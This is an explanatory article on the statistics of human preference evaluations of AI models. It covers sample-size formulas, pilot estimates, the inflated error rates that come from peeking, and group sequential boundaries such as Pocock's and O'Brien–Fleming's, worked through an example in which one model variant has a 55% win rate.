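# Sequential testing and early stopping in human preference evaluations of AI models

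## Comparing two model variants by human judgment

In a human preference evaluation, people read two AI models' answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers of language models use this method for tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a contract. They often use it to compare two variants, which are versions of one model that were trained differently. Each judgment costs money and takes time, and judgments arrive one by one, so the developer must decide when to stop collecting them. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics that deals with this decision. It provides stopping rules, which are rules for deciding from the data so far whether to stop or continue. Early stopping means ending collection before reaching the planned number of judgments.

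All of these rules build on the fixed-size test, a simpler procedure in which the team chooses the number of judgments beforehand and analyses them once, at the end.

### The task

In a typical test, both variants answer the same prompt, and a rater sees the two answers side by side without knowing which variant wrote which. The rater picks the better answer, and that choice counts as one judgment.

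The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena, a website that began collecting votes in April 2023 and is described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers chose comparisons over numerical scores because it is difficult to get a large crowd to use the same grading scale. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, covering more than 50 models. In a developer's in-house test, the team usually supplies the prompts and pays the raters.

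Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing raters, and Chatbot Arena filters out conversations that mention a model or company name for the same reason. Randomising the sides keeps raters' preference for a position on the screen from favouring either model on average. Suppose being on the left adds 4 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning. If B were always on the left, its win rate would be 4 points too high. If a coin toss decides the sides for each prompt, B gains 4 points half the time and loses 4 points the other half, so the effects cancel on average.

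Even with both precautions, the result may not hold for other prompts or raters. For example, a variant that wins on coding questions from software engineers may lose on homework questions from teenagers.

### Win rate, false positives and power

The evaluation estimates the win rate, p, which is the probability that a non-tied judgment favours the new variant. The preference margin, δ, is p − 0.5, so a win rate of 55% is a margin of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

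We will use one example throughout. A team is comparing its current variant, A, with a new variant, B. B is slightly better, with a true win rate of 55%, but the team does not know this and can only infer it from human judgments. B still loses 45% of comparisons on average, so a short run of judgments is weak evidence of which variant is better. After 20 judgments, A is ahead about one time in four.

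Statisticians treat the problem as a test of the null hypothesis that neither variant is preferred (p = 0.5). The false positive rate, α, also called the type I error rate, is the probability of declaring a winner when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of declaring a winner when there is a real difference of a stated size. The size matters because a test with high power to detect a margin of 10 points may have very little power to detect a margin of 2 points.

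In the example, the team accepts a 5% false positive rate and wants 90% power. The 5% is two-sided, so it covers false wins for both A and B. Both figures are conventions, and reasons to doubt them appear below.

### How many judgments a fixed-size test needs

The number of judgments needed depends on how much the observed share of votes for B varies between tests. If the n judgments are independent, the standard deviation of that share, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true win rate. When p is near one half, this is very close to 1/(2√n).

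When raters prefer neither variant overall, the share of judgments favoring B falls within 1.96 standard errors of one half in 95% of tests. The standard error for n judgments is 1/(2√n), so the team can hold the false positive rate, α, to 5% by declaring a winner only when the share is more than 1.96/(2√n) from one half. The number 1.96 is the two-sided z-value for α = 0.05.

Now suppose that B has a true margin of δ. The share for B then centres on 0.5 + δ, and in 90% of tests it comes out above 0.5 + δ − 1.28/(2√n), where 1.28 is the z-value for 90% power. The test reaches 90% power when this lower point just touches the line for declaring a winner:

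δ − 1.28/(2√n) = 1.96/(2√n)

Solving for n gives the general formula:

n = (z for α + z for power)² / 4δ²

At 5% error and 90% power, the formula reduces to about 2.63/δ². In the running example, δ = 0.05, so the formula gives 1,051 judgments. The team would declare B the winner if at least 558 of them (53.1%) favored B, and A the winner if 493 or fewer did.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgments at 80% power | Judgments at 90% power |
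|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 197 | 263 |
| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52.5% | 2.5 points | 3,140 | 4,203 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,906 | 6,568 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed, as the rows for 55% and 52.5% show. Detecting a difference half as large requires a standard error half as large, and the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. Changing the power has a much smaller effect. Accepting 80% power instead of 90% reduces the number of judgments by about a quarter, but doubles the risk of missing B's advantage from 10% to 20%.

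Published human evaluations have often fallen far below these numbers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) gives 50 to 100 examples as the usual sample size in research on automatic summaries. For two systems separated by one to two points on a standard word-overlap score, it estimates power of about 0.20 with 100 examples and 0.50 with 500. With 100 judgments, the team in the running example has a 17% chance of detecting B's 5-point advantage.

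Small samples also distort significant results. Card and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when experiments in language research lack power, many apparently significant differences will be exaggerated. In the example with 100 judgments, the team declares B the winner only if B takes at least 60, so whenever the team correctly detects that B is better, it overstates B's true margin of 5 points as 10 or more.

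### The margins in real preference data

The formula gives the number of judgments needed to detect a given margin, so planning a comparison requires some idea of which margins occur in practice. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimated margins from two public collections of votes on chat models. Lee used the 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 judgments each, not counting ties, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a curated benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, structured tasks and explicit grading instructions. Lee then applied the formula to each margin, at 5% error and 90% power.

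| | Arena: margin | Arena: judgments | MT-Bench: margin | MT-Bench: judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| Median among pairs within 10 points of a tie | 7.2 points | 506 | 3.7 points | 1,878 |

Most of these comparisons were easy. In the median Arena pair, one model won about 82% of the time, and 26 judgments would be enough to show it. The harder cases were the 6 of 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) and 3 of 15 MT-Bench pairs that were within 10 points of a tie. A margin of exactly 10 points needs 263 judgments, and the median of the six close Arena pairs needs 506, so Lee's statement that such margins imply at least 500 judgments is slightly too strong.

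Six pairs and three pairs are very few. Treating the 34 Arena pairs as independent draws gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 34% for the share of close pairs. Lee resampled the pairs to gauge the uncertainty in the percentiles and found wide ranges. In Arena, the 10th-percentile margin could be anywhere from 5.7 to 18.6 points, which corresponds to budgets from about 810 judgments down to 76. For MT-Bench, the range was 0.7 to 23 points, which corresponds to budgets from more than 50,000 judgments down to about 50. We can rely on the broad pattern that a few close pairs need far more judgments than the rest, but not on the particular percentages.

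It is also unclear how well the data represent the comparisons that developers care about. Lee attributes the large median margins to selection, arguing that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. Chiang and colleagues, however, report that the site concentrated votes on pairs of similar performance, which would make the margins smaller. More important, the chat votes date from 2023 and compare different models, often of very different quality. Two variants of one model share most of their training and will usually be much closer in quality. The bottom rows of the table are therefore a better guide than the median for a team like the one in the running example.

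Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences between models easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt. Across model pairs that appear in both collections, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Arena as in MT-Bench. In equal samples of 100 judgments, the median test statistic was 9.27 for MT-Bench and 6.09 for Arena. Two things weaken this evidence. Nearly every Arena prompt received only one judgment per pair, so the Arena variance includes ordinary disagreement between raters. And the MT-Bench margins are slightly smaller than the Arena margins at every percentile in the table above. Curation may well help, but these data do not settle whether it does. A team that restricts its prompts also learns only which variant is better on those prompts.

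The same analysis found similar shares of close comparisons in other media, 14.2% for generated images and 41% for computer code that raters could run. Both figures include comparisons with as few as ten judgments, where the standard error of a win rate is 16 percentage points, so many of the apparent near-ties could be noise.

### Spreading the judgments across prompts

If judgments are expensive, a team may want to collect them on the prompts where they are most informative, such as coding prompts if B's advantage shows mainly there. Lee proves a limit on what this can achieve.

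Prompts fall into types, each with a weight w equal to its share of normal use. Type i has margin δᵢ, and the team assigns it Nᵢ judgments from the total budget. The evidence from one judgment is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how well data separate two hypotheses on average. This evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the margin, lying between 2δ² and 2.25δ² for margins up to 25 points. The total evidence is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of Nᵢδᵢ² across types.

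Suppose an adversary knows how the team has allocated its judgments and chooses where the variants differ, subject to a fixed weighted average of the squared margins. The adversary will put the whole difference in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its weight. Allocating judgments in proportion to the weights is therefore the team's best choice in the worst case, up to constant factors.

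If every type has the same squared margin, a judgment is equally useful on any type, and only the total number of judgments matters. Choosing which types to judge can help when the difference is concentrated in a few of them. Lee analyses a two-stage scheme that collects a few judgments on every type, then uses the remaining judgments on the types with the largest estimated margins. In simulations, it had higher power than proportional allocation when the signal was concentrated and lower power when it was even. Replaying old votes showed no gain on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, average power across the 15 pairs rose from 0.067 to 0.081, but most pairs showed no improvement. Both figures are barely above the 5% rate at which a test would detect a difference when none exists.

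The theorem concerns the average squared margin, whereas a team choosing between A and B normally cares about the average win rate. The average squared margin can be positive even when the average win rate is 50%. Suppose that half of all prompts are coding and half are creative writing, and that B wins 60% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the creative writing ones. The average squared margin is the same as if B won 60% of both, but B's overall win rate is 50%, so users as a whole have no reason to prefer it. A scheme that shifts judgments toward one type of prompt could therefore produce a clear winner when there is none overall.

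Proportional allocation is also sensible for estimating the overall win rate, because the variance of a single judgment is close to one quarter in every type unless the margins are very large. No type therefore needs much more than its share of the judgments. Better allocation will not make up for a budget that is several times too small.

### Choosing the difference to look for

The formula requires a value for the margin δ, which the team does not know. Lee recommends estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and inserting the estimate into the formula. In the worked example, B wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, so the estimated margin is 6 points and the implied budget is 731 judgments.

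A pilot of 50 judgments is too small for this advice. The standard error of a 56% win rate is then 7 points, which is larger than the estimated margin of 6 points above 50%. A 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, which rules out a very large advantage for either variant but establishes little else. If the true win rate were 70%, fewer than 70 judgments would be enough, but because the interval includes 50%, the pilot sets no upper limit on the number needed.

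In the running example, B's true win rate is 55%. B will tie or lose in more than a quarter of 50-judgment pilots. In more than a quarter of pilots, it will win 60% or more of the judgments, which leads the team to plan for at most 263 judgments. A test with 263 judgments has about 37% power to detect the true 55% win rate, far below the 90% the team expects.

Medical statisticians have met the same problem with clinical trials. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, distinguishes the effect a study may find from the effect worth finding. A pilot gives some indication of only the first. Sim also describes a selection effect. Researchers tend to proceed to the main study only when the pilot looks good, so the pilots used to set sample sizes are disproportionately those that overestimated the effect, and the main studies are underpowered. In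 simulations Sim cites, 19% of pilots of a treatment with no effect still had results that supported going ahead.

Enlarging the pilot improves the win-rate estimate only slowly. According to *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilot trials, 60 to 100 subjects is reasonable for estimating the rate of an event. But with 100 judgments, the standard error of a win rate is still 5 percentage points, as large as B's advantage.

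In support of pilots, Lee found that the margins of Arena pairs after the first 50 votes were closely related to their later margins, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But those pairs ranged from near-ties to one-sided contests. A pilot can usefully distinguish a 30-point margin from a 5-point one, but not a 2-point margin from a 6-point one, which is usually what comparing variants of one model requires.

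The alternative is to choose δ beforehand as the smallest difference worth acting on. In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) advise that the target in a definitive clinical trial should be a difference that matters to at least one stakeholder group, such as patients. They warn against choosing whichever outcome needs the fewest subjects, and they advise recalculating the sample size under other plausible assumptions. For a model developer, the choice depends on the cost of replacing A with B, whether B is slower or more expensive to run, and how noticeable a given win rate is to users. If the team would not switch for a win rate below 55%, then 1,051 is the right sample size whatever the true margin is. If the true margin is 2 points, the test will probably miss it, which the team has accepted in advance.

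Under this approach, a pilot can still show whether raters understand the instructions, how long a judgment takes and how often raters call a tie, all of which affect the cost of the main test.

### Three meanings of "enough"

So far, "enough" has meant enough to control the two error rates. Cook and colleagues mention other approaches to sample size, based on precision and on the value of information. These approaches define "enough" differently, and disagreements about when to stop are sometimes about which definition a team needs.

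A team that wants to declare a winner and rarely be wrong needs a test with a controlled error rate. At a 5% error rate, if the team ran many such tests on equally good variants, it would announce a false winner in 5% of them. The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single result. This standard is appropriate when others will rely on the result, as with a published ranking, but even there, practice often falls short. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined leaderboards that use automatic benchmark scores instead of human votes. On one of them, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few test items to separate the two models at 5% error and 80% power.

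**A precise estimate.** A team that wants to know how much better B is can measure precision by the width of the confidence interval. A 95% interval of plus or minus h takes about 0.96/h² judgments, which is 385 for 5 points, 1,068 for 3 points and 9,604 for 1 point. The formula does not include the true margin, so a team can plan for precision without guessing δ. In the running example, the two standards require nearly the same number of judgments, since 1,051 judgments give an interval of plus or minus 3 points. The requirements differ more when the comparison is easy. If B's true win rate were 80%, about 30 judgments would be enough to name it the winner, but the interval would still be about plus or minus 14 points.

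An interval also helps prevent misreading a test that finds no winner. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives the example of an early trial of a pair of drugs for severe COVID-19. In the trial, 19.2% of the treated patients died, compared with 25.0% of the others, and the interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. The data were compatible with a large benefit and also with some harm, but the investigators concluded that they had observed no benefit. Likewise, a preference test that ends without a winner does not show that the variants are equal, because showing equality requires a separate test.

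**A decision that more data would not improve.** A team may only need to choose which variant to release, not make a claim or measure a margin. Manski argues that hypothesis tests are poorly suited to this choice. They allow a 10% to 20% chance of missing an improvement but only a 5% chance of a false one, with no justification for the difference. They also don't account for how much a wrong choice loses, which is very little when the two options are nearly equal.

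The proposed replacement is to limit the expected loss, or regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by how much worse it is. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, calculated how large a trial must be to keep this loss below a chosen limit, whatever the treatments' true success rates. With two groups of patients and an outcome that is either success or failure, 145 patients per group are enough to keep the expected loss within one percentage point of success if doctors then adopt the treatment that did better. If doctors adopt the new treatment only after a significant result at the 5% level, the trial needs 3,488 per group.

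The same reasoning applies to side-by-side judgments. If the team releases whichever variant gets more votes, choosing the worse one loses the true margin in win rate, δ. With n judgments, the chance of that mistake is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2δ√n. The expected loss is δ times this probability, and its maximum over all margins is about 0.085/√n. Keeping the maximum within 1 point takes 73 judgments. With that many, the worst case is a true margin of about 4.4 points, where the team chooses wrongly 23% of the time.

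The full test with 1,051 judgments does worse on this measure if the team keeps A whenever there is no significant winner, with a maximum expected loss of about 1.6 points. The loss is greatest when B's true margin is near 2.5 points, because the test then fails to detect B's advantage more than 60% of the time. Most of the extra judgments serve to reduce the risk of replacing A with a worse model.

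Protecting A by putting the burden of proof on B is reasonable if switching takes substantial money or effort, or if B might have faults that raters do not see in a single answer. It is hard to justify if switching is easy and reversible. The limit of 1 point is also a choice. A developer who makes dozens of such decisions in a row, each building on the last, may want a stricter limit, such as half a point, which requires 289 judgments. A team that stops at 73 judgments should not announce that B is better, since its interval extends more than 11 points on either side of the estimate.

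The calculation can also include the cost of collecting data, in what Cook and colleagues call a value of information analysis. Another observation is then worth collecting only if its expected benefit to the decision exceeds its cost. A related limit applies when the test participants belong to the population that the decision will affect. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, study an organisation that tries two options on equal halves of a sample from a finite population, then gives everyone else the option that did better. A larger test makes the final choice more reliable, but it exposes more people to the inferior option and leaves fewer to benefit from the choice. They show, under a normal approximation, that testing more than a third of the population is always worse than testing exactly a third, whatever the effect size or noise. For a feature with 3,000 users,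 that caps a live experiment at 1,000 of them. The cap does not apply to a team that pays outside raters, because their judgments put no user on the worse variant.

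## Why repeated looks at the data raise the error rate

The fixed-size test is valid only for its one planned analysis. But judgments arrive over days or weeks, and the team can watch the count as it grows. *Early Stopping*, a chapter on the design of experiments, mentions good reasons to look, including the cost of each observation and the value of moving on to the next experiment sooner. If B is far ahead after 200 judgments, paying for another 851 seems wasteful.

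A look is one analysis of the data so far, after which collection may stop. Peeking means taking several looks with a test that is valid for only one, and stopping when it shows a winner. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, describes how companies peek when they test two versions of a web page on their visitors. They check a dashboard regularly and risk taking its reports of significance at face value. Automated tests of language models also commonly use staged stopping. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review methods that check after each stage whether a comparison is settled, and warn that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule.

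### Five looks at two equal variants

Suppose A and B are equally good, so declaring either one the winner is an error. The team plans to collect up to 1,000 judgments and runs a test after every 200. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if raters prefer neither variant. The team stops and declares a winner the first time the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when B's share of the votes is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half.

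| Judgments so far | Votes B needs to win | Chance that a false winner first appears here | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 114 (57.0%) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 400 | 220 (55.0%) | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 600 | 325 (54.2%) | 2.4% | 10.7% |
| 800 | 428 (53.5%) | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 531 (53.1%) | 1.6% | 14.2% |

These chances come from *Group sequential design theory and notation in brief*, part of the manual for a program that plans clinical trials. It gives the chance of a false win in one direction for five equally spaced looks at this threshold, and doubling its figures accounts for false wins by either A or B.

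The first look has the intended 5% error rate. The other 95% of tests continue, and each later look gives them another chance to produce a false winner. By 1,000 judgments the total error rate is 14.2%, nearly three times what the team believes it is. A single test at 1,000 judgments would have had a 5% error rate.

When there is no real difference, B's share of the votes fluctuates around 50%. A single test at 1,000 votes depends only on the final share. With peeking, a large swing at any of the five looks is enough to produce a false positive, and stopping prevents later votes from correcting it. Suppose B gets 115 of the first 200 votes and the team stops. If the team had continued and the next 800 votes had split evenly, B would have finished with 515 out of 1,000, short of the 531 needed for a significant result.

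### How the error grows with the number of looks

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials in 1969. Their problem was very close to that of human preference evaluations. Armitage recalls in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (2013) that the simplest sequential trials produced a series of "preferences" for one of two treatments. Investigators paired patients and recorded which did better, or gave one patient both treatments in random order.

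The next table shows the chance of at least one false winner when the looks are equally spaced and each uses the 5% threshold. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints the 1969 figures for 10 or more looks. The last column shows what the chance would be if each look used entirely new data.

| Looks | Chance of a false winner | If every look used new data |
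|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The last column is 1 − 0.95^k, where k is the number of looks. Each look has a 95% chance of avoiding a false winner, so if the looks were independent, the chance that all k avoid one would be 0.95^k.

The true rates are lower because successive looks share data. The look at 400 judgments includes the 200 judgments from the first look, so the same lucky streak can produce a false winner at both. If the team keeps collecting after the first false winner, about 1.7% of tests produce a false winner at both looks, compared with 0.25% if the looks were independent. The chance of a false winner in at least one look is therefore 5% + 5% − 1.7%, or about 8.3%.

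A second look adds less to the error rate when it shares more of its data with the first. The z-score at each look is the distance of B's share from one half, measured in standard errors. The correlation between the z-scores at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger. It is 0.71 between 200 and 400 judgments, and 0.89 between 800 and 1,000. The first few extra looks therefore raise the error rate more than later ones do. Going from one look to five adds 9 percentage points, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 5.

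These figures assume that many votes arrive between looks. If the team tests after every vote, the rates are lower at first, because votes come in whole numbers. After five votes, even a 5–0 result has a p-value of 0.0625, so no false winner is possible yet. Ludbrook's table gives a rate of 5.5% after 10 votes, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the calculation by simulating a fair coin and found a rate of about 26% after 150 tosses.

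### Unlimited looks

If the team keeps collecting judgments and checking the results forever, it is certain to find a false winner eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total of random results strays from its average. After n judgments, the largest swings of the z-score in either direction keep reaching about √(2 ln ln n). This grows without limit, so the z-score must eventually pass 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

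The formula grows extremely slowly, though, from about 1.97 at a thousand judgments to 2.29 at a million. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who remarked on its "fabulous slowness" and concluded that the objection to p-values was theoretical rather than practical. Good was right for a very strict threshold, such as the five standard errors that particle physicists customarily require, because the formula does not reach 5 until n has more than 100,000 digits.

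At the usual 5% level, 100 looks give a 37% chance of a false winner, which is far from certain but already much too high. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated experimenters who tested continuously, and by 10,000 observations the error rate was more than twice the intended rate, even under a policy that also took the test's estimated power into account.

### A simulation with six equal models

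The error rate can be higher when a team monitors several models at once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six models that each answered about 60% of questions correctly, so any claim that one was better than another was false. They recalculated each model's range of possible ranks at 200 equally spaced looks over 2,000 questions, using standard methods designed for a single look and a 5% error rate. At least one look produced a false claim in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with the paired z-test.

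Ranking six models takes many comparisons, and each one can produce an error even without peeking. Khosravi and Huo therefore corrected for the number of comparisons and checked that the correction worked. At a single planned look, the two error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. They conclude that repeated looking alone caused the excess errors. This is convincing for the McNemar test, which is valid at any fixed sample size. The z-test, however, relies on an approximation that is poor for very small samples. The first looks came after only 10 or 20 questions, so the poor approximation probably explains part of the difference between 30% and 51%.

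Six exact ties are also the worst case. When the simulation had only two tied pairs, the rates fell to 9.7% and 18%. With no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, they were 4.6% and 11.7%. On real results from 20 leading models, repeated looks with the single-look methods led to false claims in at most 4% of runs, excluding one benchmark whose scoring did not suit the McNemar test. Most of those models truly differed, which leaves less room for false claims, whereas two variants of one model are often much closer to a tie.

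The simulation used right and wrong answers rather than human preferences, but the McNemar test ignores questions on which two models do equally well, just as a preference test ignores ties. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing at random between two profiles. Continuous monitoring with ordinary p-values again severely inflated the false positive rate.

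### Which practices count as peeking

Extending a test because its result was inconclusive is a form of peeking, even if the researchers originally intended to look only once. Ludbrook describes laboratory researchers who find that their results are not quite significant, do a few more experiments, and repeat this until they reach a p-value of 0.05 or give up. Suppose the team in the running example finds no winner after 1,051 judgments and collects 200 more. If it does this whenever the first test finds no winner, its error rate rises from 5% to about 6.9%. If it does so only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, the rate rises to about 6.1%.

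Extending a test once by a small amount raises the error rate only a little, but each further extension raises it more. In a simulation in *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), an experimenter who kept adding participants after non-significant results had an error rate of about 15%.

Ludbrook is more sympathetic to researchers who use the first results to calculate a new sample size and then collect exactly that many observations. These researchers still raise their error rate, although Ludbrook reports one view that the final analysis needs no adjustment. They would have declared a winner at the first analysis if it had been significant, so they had already taken a 5% risk of a false winner, and the second analysis adds to it.

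**Stopping only when the favoured variant leads.** A team that hopes to release B might stop early if B is significantly ahead but continue if A is. This is still peeking, and with five looks it raises the chance of a false win for B from 2.5% to 7.1%. If the team also declares A the winner when A is significantly ahead at 1,000 judgments, the total error rate is about 9.6%. That is lower than the 14.2% from stopping early for either variant, but most of the false wins go to B.

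A team may check the running results to find broken software or confused raters. If it always collects all 1,000 judgments and bases its conclusion only on the final test, the error rate stays at 5% however often it looks, because looking changes neither the data nor the time of the test. This no longer holds if a manager can release B after seeing a good interim result, or if the team rewrites the raters' instructions because B is behind.

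Stopping for a reason unrelated to the votes also doesn't raise the error rate. If a budget cut ends the evaluation after 600 judgments, a test at that point still has a 5% error rate. But an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the reason is genuine. In Good's example, a statistician could cheat by claiming to have "a train to catch" when the results look favorable.

**Testing many subgroups once.** Suppose the team waits until the end, then tests for a winner separately in 20 languages. If the variants are equally good in every language and each language has its own judgments, the chance of at least one false winner is 64%, as *Multiple significance tests* calculates for 20 independent tests. This problem is called multiple testing. It differs from peeking, which is testing one hypothesis repeatedly as the data grow, so waiting for the planned sample size doesn't prevent it. A team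 that checks every language every week has both problems.

### When more false winners are acceptable

A team might accept all this and still decide to peek. If A and B are equally good, releasing B by mistake doesn't harm users, and the team loses only what it spent on switching. Peeking also rarely selects a variant that is noticeably worse. If B's true win rate is 48%, it has about a 0.7% chance of falsely winning at the first look, after 200 judgments. That is ten times its chance in a single test after 1,000 judgments, but still small. When switching is easy and reversible, a 5% limit on false wins may well be too strict, for the reasons Manski gives.

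This is a good argument for a higher error rate, but the team should choose that rate and know what it is. If it fixes five equally spaced looks in advance and reports an error rate of 14%, its procedure is a valid sequential test, but it would be wrong to report 5%. A team that looks whenever someone is curious can't report any rate with confidence, because the rate depends on the number and spacing of the looks. Readers can't work it out from the final data either. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, note that scientific articles rarely mention this kind of stopping, perhaps because the researchers don't realise it matters.

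Choosing the rate openly also lets the team compare alternatives. In the running example, a fixed-size test with a 14% error rate needs about 760 judgments for 90% power, instead of 1,051. The team can weigh the smaller sample against the extra false winners it should expect, about seven instead of two or three over 50 comparisons of equally good variants. Even false winners that don't harm users may mislead the team about which training changes work.

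A team that looks at the data several times needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall error rate at 5%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the table McPherson published for doctors. With ten looks, stopping only when the p-value is below 0.0107 brings the overall rate back to 5%.

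## Group sequential designs and alpha spending

McPherson's stricter threshold is an early example of a group sequential design. In such a design, the team collects judgments in batches, takes a look at the results after each batch, and stops if the z-score has reached the boundary for that look. The boundaries are high enough that the total chance of a false winner across all looks is α. Statisticians developed these designs for clinical trials, in which a committee meets every few months to review the results. They also suit preference evaluations, because teams often buy judgments in batches. According to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), the classic versions are still the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms.

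### Constructing the boundaries

The team begins by fixing the maximum number of judgments and the number of looks. Suppose it chooses five equally spaced looks.

It then needs the joint distribution of the z-scores at the five looks when raters prefer neither variant. Let B's lead be the number of votes for B minus the number for A. Each vote moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so after n votes the lead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n, and the z-score is the lead divided by √n. New votes don't depend on old ones, so the lead at a later look is the earlier lead plus an independent change. The correlation between the z-scores after n₁ and n₂ votes is therefore √(n₁/n₂), as given earlier. If the batches are reasonably large, the five z-scores together follow a multivariate normal distribution that these correlations describe completely. *Group Sequential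 Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024) lists many other statistics with the same structure, including comparisons of average outcomes and of survival times, which is why boundaries from drug trials also work for votes.

The boundaries b₁ to b₅ must satisfy one equation when the null hypothesis is true:

P(|Z₁| ≥ b₁ or |Z₂| ≥ b₂ or … or |Z₅| ≥ b₅) = α

A computer calculates this probability one look at a time. It starts with the distribution of the lead at the first look and removes the part beyond the boundary, which is the chance of a false winner at that look. It then combines what remains with the distribution of the next batch's votes, removes the part beyond the second boundary, and repeats this for each later look. With a boundary of 2.41 at every look, about 1.6% of tests produce a false winner at the first look and another 1.2% at the second. The last three looks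 add 2.2%, for a total of 5%. If the total were too high, the computer would raise the boundaries and repeat the calculation.

One equation can't determine five boundaries, so the team can choose whether to use most of the 5% at the early looks, save most of it for the end, or spread it evenly.

### Two classic boundaries

Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977). The paper's exact calculations assume normally distributed outcomes, but simulations showed the method also works for other kinds of data. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of the look. For five looks and α = 5%, Pocock's boundary is 2.41 throughout, and O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 4.56 to 2.04.

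Repeated looks reduce power slightly because a result must pass a stricter test. To keep 90% power, the team must be ready to collect more than the 1,051 judgments of the fixed-size test. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* gives the maximum as 1.21 times the fixed size for Pocock's boundary and 1.03 times for O'Brien and Fleming's. With less rounded multipliers, the maximums for the running example are about 1,269 and 1,079 judgments.

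| Look | Pocock: judgments | z needed | B's share needed | O'Brien–Fleming: judgments | z needed | B's share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 2.41 | 57.6% | 216 | 4.56 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 508 | 2.41 | 55.4% | 432 | 3.23 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 761 | 2.41 | 54.4% | 647 | 2.63 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 1,015 | 2.41 | 53.8% | 863 | 2.28 | 53.9% |
| 5 | 1,269 | 2.41 | 53.4% | 1,079 | 2.04 | 53.1% |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is easier to understand in votes than as a list of z-scores. B wins if it leads A by about 67 votes at any look, from the first at 216 judgments to the last at 1,079. A fixed-size test with 1,051 judgments requires a lead of about 64, so the four extra looks add only about 3 votes to the required lead and 28 judgments to the maximum sample. If B's true win rate is 55%, it reaches the 67-vote lead at the first look in only about one in a thousand tests. Pocock's boundary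 requires a lead of about 39 votes at the first look, rising to about 86 at the last. This gives B a 21% chance of winning at the first look, but B needs a larger lead than under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary if the test runs to the end.

### What each boundary costs

If B's true win rate is 55%, the average sample size is 0.68 times the fixed size with Pocock's boundary and 0.75 times with O'Brien and Fleming's, based on Zhang's figures. The next table gives these averages as numbers of judgments, along with averages for equal variants and for a 60% win rate that were calculated with the same boundaries.

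| Design | Maximum | Average if B's win rate is 50% | Average if 55% | Average if 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,269 | 1,240 | 715 | 310 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,079 | 1,070 | 788 | 460 |

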